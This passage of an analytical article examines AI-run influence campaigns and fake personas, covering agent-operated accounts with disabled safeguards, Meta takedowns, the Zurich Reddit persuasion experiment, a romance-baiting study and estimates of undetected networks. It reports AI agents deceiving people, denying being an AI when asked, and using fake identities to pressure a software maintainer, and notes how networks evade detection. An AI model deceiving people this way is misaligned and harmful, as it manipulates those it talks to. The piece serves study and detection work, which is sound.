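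The allegation gets weaker at each step. The sharing figure is weak evidence because half of four shares is only two, although Johnston adds that the site quoted Hynes without mentioning Novus's apparent role and that its coverage suited several Novus clients. This gives some reason to suspect Novus, but it doesn't show that Targeted Victory, the fund or OpenAI ordered the site or knew about it. The Tom's Hardware article includes no reply from any of them.

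Not everyone was as cautious as Calvin, since The Wire did publish quotations from real people. Chen needed very little memory or life story, as did the seven invented journalists that OpenAI exposed, but the Chen persona failed when somebody checked whether he existed.

### Hundreds of agents

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the story, the operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts by themselves and filled them with false posts about politics. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

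If that is accurate, it goes well beyond using a model to write posts. But the newspaper didn't name the sources of the most striking claims.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Agents opened accounts by themselves | Unnamed US officials and security researchers |
| Agents handled every stage, including coordination | Unnamed US officials |
| Iran and China backed two of the campaigns | Unnamed people with knowledge of the campaigns |
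| An Iran-based network posed as Americans and had about 79,400 followers | Meta |
| Agents controlled about 1,000 accounts for the Israeli company IntelEye | IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek |

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that no company can shut down a model running on an operator's own hardware, and Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University expected campaigns led by agents to become more common. Both were commenting on the technology, and their remarks don't confirm what these particular agents did.

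The same unnamed sources called the campaigns crude. The Chinese campaign is the least supported by public evidence. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks before the story, describes networks from Russia, Iran, Israel and several European countries, but none from China.

### The Iranian accounts

Meta's report describes what appears to be the Iranian campaign. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts whose owners claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran accounts that posted political memes, many critical of Republicans, and tagged real journalists and politicians. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also treats this as the campaign in the newspaper's story, and the follower counts match.

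Meta says the operators made some of the content with AI, but its description of this network doesn't mention agents. Hundreds of agents would also be a lot for 35 accounts, although the campaign may have had other accounts on X and TikTok. So far, there is good evidence that an Iranian network used AI to help run fake American personas, but the claim that agents ran it by themselves comes only from unnamed officials.

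The campaign's followers are weak evidence of how convincing the individual personas were, because people can follow a meme account without caring who runs it. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate", which is more than most state-backed campaigns get. The operators also messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose joint projects, and none accepted. Some may have been suspicious, though busy people also ignore most messages from strangers.

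Meta has only partly explained how it found the accounts. It credits an internal investigation, and says more generally that behaviour, technical evidence and network analysis exposed the networks in its report. The Iranian accounts connected only through the United States and Canada, so a location check like X's might have supported their story. Meta still linked them to Iran, presumably with evidence that other users couldn't see.

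### IntelEye and a second Israeli company

An unnamed US security official said that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former staff of the spyware firm NSO Group, had used agents to create thousands of accounts. The accounts joined discussions of Israel's October election and posted both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

"IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek told The New York Times. He said the company had used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, in a defensive experiment on how people could misuse poorly protected models and how to detect them. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and their comments achieved little. ynet's Hebrew article *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין* adds that the model chose its own subjects and wording. Sellek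 conceded that the company should have told the platforms.

Sellek contradicts the official on whether IntelEye's agents opened its accounts. If IntelEye bought them, the agents didn't open them. He is the only named person with first-hand knowledge of any of these campaigns, and his statements support autonomous posting but not autonomous account creation. He also has an obvious interest in calling the work research. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with an experiment, but also with an operator who wants attention or wants to make the argument angrier.

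Meta's spokesperson called it an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and told The New York Times that automated detection had removed most of them. This is good evidence that a platform can catch agent-run accounts in bulk, but weaker evidence about a persona with a long history, such as Carol.

The second Israeli company is harder to identify. The Times of Israel matches it to a commercial operation in Meta's report. That operation ran 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, some of which posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Britain and Togo. Clusters of automated accounts wrote relevant comments under their posts to make the posts look popular. The operators called this system "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, but Meta doesn't say how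 many were real.

Meta says the operation sent its requests to an AI platform through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. That sounds more like a hosted service than a model on private hardware, although some services host open-weight models. If another company hosted the model, it could have seen the requests, whereas the newspaper's account suggests that no outside company could.

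The French government's counter-disinformation service, Viginum, has accused an Israeli company called BlackCore of running smear campaigns, according to Truthout's *Israeli Firm Accused of Launching Smear Campaigns During US, European Elections*. The alleged targets included French municipal elections, Togo, Angola and the New York mayoral race, all of which also appear in Meta's description of the Israeli network. The overlap suggests that the two operations are the same but doesn't establish it, because Meta doesn't name a company.

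### Personas kept apart

Meta's report also describes two networks that kept parts of their operations separate. One, from Iran, used fake personas of researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates to reach readers in Africa, and minimized the technical overlap between its accounts. The other, aimed at Azerbaijan, used separate staff and devices for its media brands. Meta removed both, which shows that separation can fail, but the report would not include networks that stayed hidden because of it.

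Personas with detailed life stories were also eventually exposed. Minval Politika's *Meta удалила сотни связанных с Ираном аккаунтов* quotes an earlier Meta report on 727 Facebook and Instagram accounts that also targeted Azerbaijan. The personas had families, schools and jobs, and some claimed to belong to the Azerbaijani community in Moscow. The network had been active since 2022, and Meta removed it in early 2026. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI.

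Some operators still make little effort to vary what their accounts do. According to The New Arab's *Fake Iranian accounts promoted Netanyahu in Israeli election*, the newspaper Haaretz found 1,653 X accounts that posed as Iranians and promoted Netanyahu before the 27 October 2026 vote. Two of them published 109 identical posts and responded to 232 posts by other people at the same moment or within five minutes of each other.

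That is strong evidence about those two accounts but much weaker about the other 1,651. The accounts had earlier promoted the exiled Iranian prince Reza Pahlavi, and many of his real supporters might also favour Netanyahu. The operators remain unidentified, and Netanyahu's office and party deny involvement. The report doesn't mention language models.

### What gave the first lead

The table lists 12 networks. It leaves out the Chinese campaign because too little about it is public. Running times are approximate and end at removal or publication, since the date of discovery is rarely known.

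| Network | First lead | Time it had run |
|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | Leftover model text | Not known |
| Clemson's network, 2024 | Probably leftover model text | At least nine months |
| Meliorator, 2024 | Not public | Up to two and a half years |
| PromptPasta, 2025 | Account details and behaviour | Nine months |
| DFRLab's YouTube channels, 2026 | Not stated | Eight or nine months |
| Pundit by Prompt, 2026 | Not stated | Under seven months for most channels |
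| The Wire by Acutus, 2026 | Suspicion by a person contacted | Some months |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans, 2026 | Meta's internal investigation | Up to eight months in 2026 |
| IntelEye, 2026 | Probably Meta's automated detection | Not clear |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network, 2026 | Meta's investigation in the region | At least four months |
| Azerbaijani personas, 2026 | Not stated | About four years |
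| Accounts posing as Iranians, 2026 | Not stated | Not known |

The first lead came from text in two cases, from account details and behaviour in one, and from a person's suspicion in one. Meta detected three more itself, but outsiders cannot separate the behavioural evidence from the technical evidence in those cases. The first lead in the other five is unknown. Infrastructure is not confirmed as the first lead in any case, although it may have started some of Meta's investigations. It also provided some of the best proof against Meliorator.

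Twelve cases are too few to rank the detection methods, and each method is better at finding some kinds of network than others. For example, a search for leftover text can only find operators who don't check their posts. The two cases that began with such a search date from 2023 and 2024, which might mean that operators have since become more careful or that researchers now look for other things.

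The running times are biased in both directions, because a platform has little reason to report on a network it removed in the first week, and a network nobody has found has no end date. Still, several of these networks lasted most of a year despite mistakes a careful reader could have spotted, such as a 2025 post with the hashtag #Trump2021. Exposure didn't always shut a network down either, and 23 of the 26 YouTube channels were still active when DFRLab published its findings.

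## AI personas that went unnoticed while they ran

The last two sections cover only networks that investigators found, so they are weak evidence of how often personas escape notice. Researchers can avoid part of this selection bias by running personas themselves, because they know from the start which accounts are fake and can see whether anybody notices.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich joined these debates using accounts whose comments came from language models. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports comments on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after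 backlash* reports 1,783 comments in total, and Alpert and Adams's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025) reports 34 accounts.

Some accounts claimed personal experience of the subject. The forum's moderators said in a public announcement that the invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that another account claimed to be run by someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

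The comments earned deltas 18% of the time with those guesses and 17% without them, compared with 3% for human comments. Alpert and Adams object that the team didn't control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the users it persuaded may have been bots too. More than half of the posts had been deleted, so the team left them out of its analysis.

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The moderators apparently hadn't noticed either. They learned of the experiment when the team wrote to them in March 2025, and told the forum's members on 26 April.

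The users' silence is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody suspected the accounts. A forum rule normally restricts accusing others of being fake, and the moderators had to explain that it didn't apply to discussion of the fake accounts in the comments on their announcement. A reader who doubts somebody's claim to be a rape victim also has good reason not to say so in public. The draft doesn't report whether anyone complained privately.

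The personas' task was also easy. The 34 accounts averaged about 52 comments each, or roughly three a week, compared with Carol's 40. Most of what a persona needed was in the post it was answering, so it needed very little memory of its own life. A researcher also read every comment before it was posted. This was meant to prevent harm, but the researcher could also have caught an obvious contradiction or a leftover error message.

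### What Reddit had already removed

Reddit detected more of the accounts than its users did. It had removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) when the moderators published their list, and the other 13 were still active. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the team disclosed the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

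Reddit had removed at least some of the accounts before the moderators complained, going by the moderators' own account. They say the list the researchers gave them when they got in touch included accounts that were already gone. Alpert and Adams, however, say the order of events is unclear and ask why Reddit waited for the complaint.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known about the experiment. That is consistent with the removals, because a platform can ban an account without knowing who runs it. Reddit probably hadn't linked all 34 accounts either, since it would then have had little reason to leave 13 of them up. It detected many of the accounts in one of the four senses of the word, by finding them objectionable. It didn't trace them to the researchers, and nobody has shown that it recognised the text as machine-written.

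This is one of the few cases where outsiders know both how many conversational personas one operator ran on a large platform and how many the platform removed. The 62% is still a poor estimate of the share of such accounts that Reddit catches, because one team ran them all, probably with similar habits, and Reddit hasn't explained how it identified them.

### The ethical findings

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding, and the team ignored much of it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and nobody who received one had agreed to take part.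 The team also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

The moderators also say the committee had authorised values-based arguments, and that the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. After the moderators complained, the committee investigated, gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It didn't oppose publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

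It remains unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that nobody at the university worked on it while it ran.

Outside experts judged the experiment more harshly than the committee did. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, also doubted the quality of the science.

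The researchers defended the study as too important to forgo, then apologised, dropped their plan to publish and stopped using the data. Their claim that nobody raised concerns therefore comes from a draft, and other researchers have had little chance to check it.

### A week of conversation with an agent

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a closer relationship in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, with their ethics board's approval. They studied romance-baiting, a scam in which somebody befriends or courts a victim for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of whom traffickers had forced to work in scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people, 87% made first contact or built trust, mostly by text.

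All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. None described a model running the whole scam. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

In the experiment, 22 volunteers texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each one. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

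The agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more than the human partners (p ≈ 0.007). The agent did best on emotional trust and connection, but its lead on reliability wasn't statistically significant.

The results are striking, but the study was small. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were also university staff doing this as one of their duties. Real scammers have months of practice and more reason to win people over, because their employers punish them for failing.

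Some volunteers briefly suspected a machine, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked the agent whether it was using AI, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. The agent also had memory failures like those described earlier, forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time. People accepted excuses such as "I am so forgetful today", which suggests that a slip that would interest an investigator can look like ordinary absent-mindedness to a friend.

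When the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see warning signs as obvious once the truth is known. Hindsight bias can explain why the volunteers felt they should have realised, but not why they chose correctly. If all 22 had guessed, the chance of at least 20 being right would be about 0.006%. The conversations must have contained clues that the volunteers apparently had no reason to put together until the researchers asked.

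It was also an easy question, because they knew that exactly one of two partners was a machine. Nobody gives Carol's neighbours that hint.

Asking a persona whether it is a machine is a poor test. Researchers put five versions of the question to the agent's persona 20 times each on three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and it never admitted to being an AI in 300 attempts. Automatic filters were no more useful, because friendly messages contain nothing for them to catch. The researchers ran three filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and every message they flagged was harmless.

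### People who know a machine may be present

People are better at spotting an AI when they are looking for one and can learn from their mistakes. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a live game on two days and voted on which player was an AI. Across the 215 votes analysed, the odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% with each round and were about 51% higher on the second day.

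A pupil with an even chance of being right in one round would have about a 72% chance five rounds later. In the original round on the second day, the chance would be 60%, so a day's experience was worth about two extra rounds. The second day doesn't seem to have been much easier, because a separate set of judgements was about 92% accurate on both days. Some pupils tested players by asking about having a body or about their surroundings, which people in an online forum have little reason to ask.

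Reading more of a conversation doesn't seem to help people spot artificial users as much as practice does. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real Reddit discussions from ones that language models had written. Participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases, and longer conversations made no significant difference. Some participants noticed that the artificial users agreed with one another too much. That clue could help expose a persona network, since its members have to agree about something, but a reader would need to see several of them together.

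Five days weren't enough in the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, where nearly half the bots went unreported.

People whose job is to check things may be harder to fool. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, released in August 2026, describes an AI agent under test that used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

### Short tests and few personas

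These studies all found that people rarely identify an AI persona during ordinary conversation. This does not show that one operator can run a hundred of them for six months.

| | Fake accounts or partners | Time | Did a platform look for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | 34 accounts | About four months | Yes, and it removed 21 |
| Romance-baiting study | One agent per volunteer | Seven days | Not reported |
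| School game | An AI player | Two days | No platform involved |
| La Gatta and colleagues | 80 bots | Five days | Not during the experiment, as far as reported |

The romance-baiting study involved almost none of the problems of running a network of personas. Each volunteer talked privately to one agent, so no outsider could compare what it told different people, and the agents had no shared cause that could link them. There were more ways to link the Reddit accounts, but the team measured how well they persuaded people, not whether an investigator could connect them.

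Neither study tested personas that were both long-running and very active. The Iranian journalist personas lasted about 15 months, but each published roughly one article a month.

Dropouts may also have made the agent look more convincing. Ten of the 32 people enrolled in the romance-baiting study left before the end. Gressel and colleagues say they left for lack of time or interest, but some might have lost interest because their partner seemed oddly mechanical.

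Ethical limits make longer tests difficult. Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days partly because they didn't want volunteers to become too attached to somebody who didn't exist. Operators of real campaigns don't have this concern, so published experiments will probably remain shorter than the campaigns they are meant to represent.

Both experiments also used older models, from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more convincing. But people have since had more practice at recognising machine-written text and have more reason to suspect it.

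### Estimating how many networks nobody has found

Experiments can show how a known persona fares, but not how many unknown networks exist. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Two separate searches for persona networks could serve as the two catches in this method, called capture-recapture.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform finds 200 networks in a year, outside researchers find 150, and 30 networks appear on both lists. The platform has found 30 of the researchers' 150, or 20%. If those 150 are a fair sample of all networks, the platform has found about 20% of the total, so its 200 networks imply a total of 1,000:

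estimated total = platform's finds × researchers' finds ÷ finds in common = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different networks (200 + 150 − 30), so if the total is 1,000, neither group had found the other 680. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone gives the total a plausible range of roughly 700 to 1,300.

A bigger problem is that some networks are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 500 careless networks and 5,000 careful ones. The platform finds 30% of the careless networks and the researchers find 20%, but each finds only 1% of the careful ones.

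| | True number | Platform finds | Researchers find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless networks | 500 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| Careful networks | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| All networks | 5,500 | 200 | 150 | about 30 |

The lists look the same as before and still give an estimate of about 1,000, although the true number is 5,500. The estimate is too low because both groups keep finding the careless networks, and the large overlap makes their searches look more complete than they are. The calculation also leaves out any networks that neither group could ever find, so an estimate of this kind is better read as a minimum.

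Shared leads also lower the estimate. If the platform tells researchers about a network and the researchers then publish their own report, the overlap grows even though they didn't find the network independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged such leads, as in the Kenyan case, so their published lists wouldn't count as independent.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the platform looks mostly for scams and the researchers mostly for political propaganda, their lists will overlap less even if both searches are thorough. The overlap will also look too small if the two groups give the same network different names. If they missed 10 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The uncertainty over whether BlackCore ran the "Mother-Child" network shows how easily a match could be missed.
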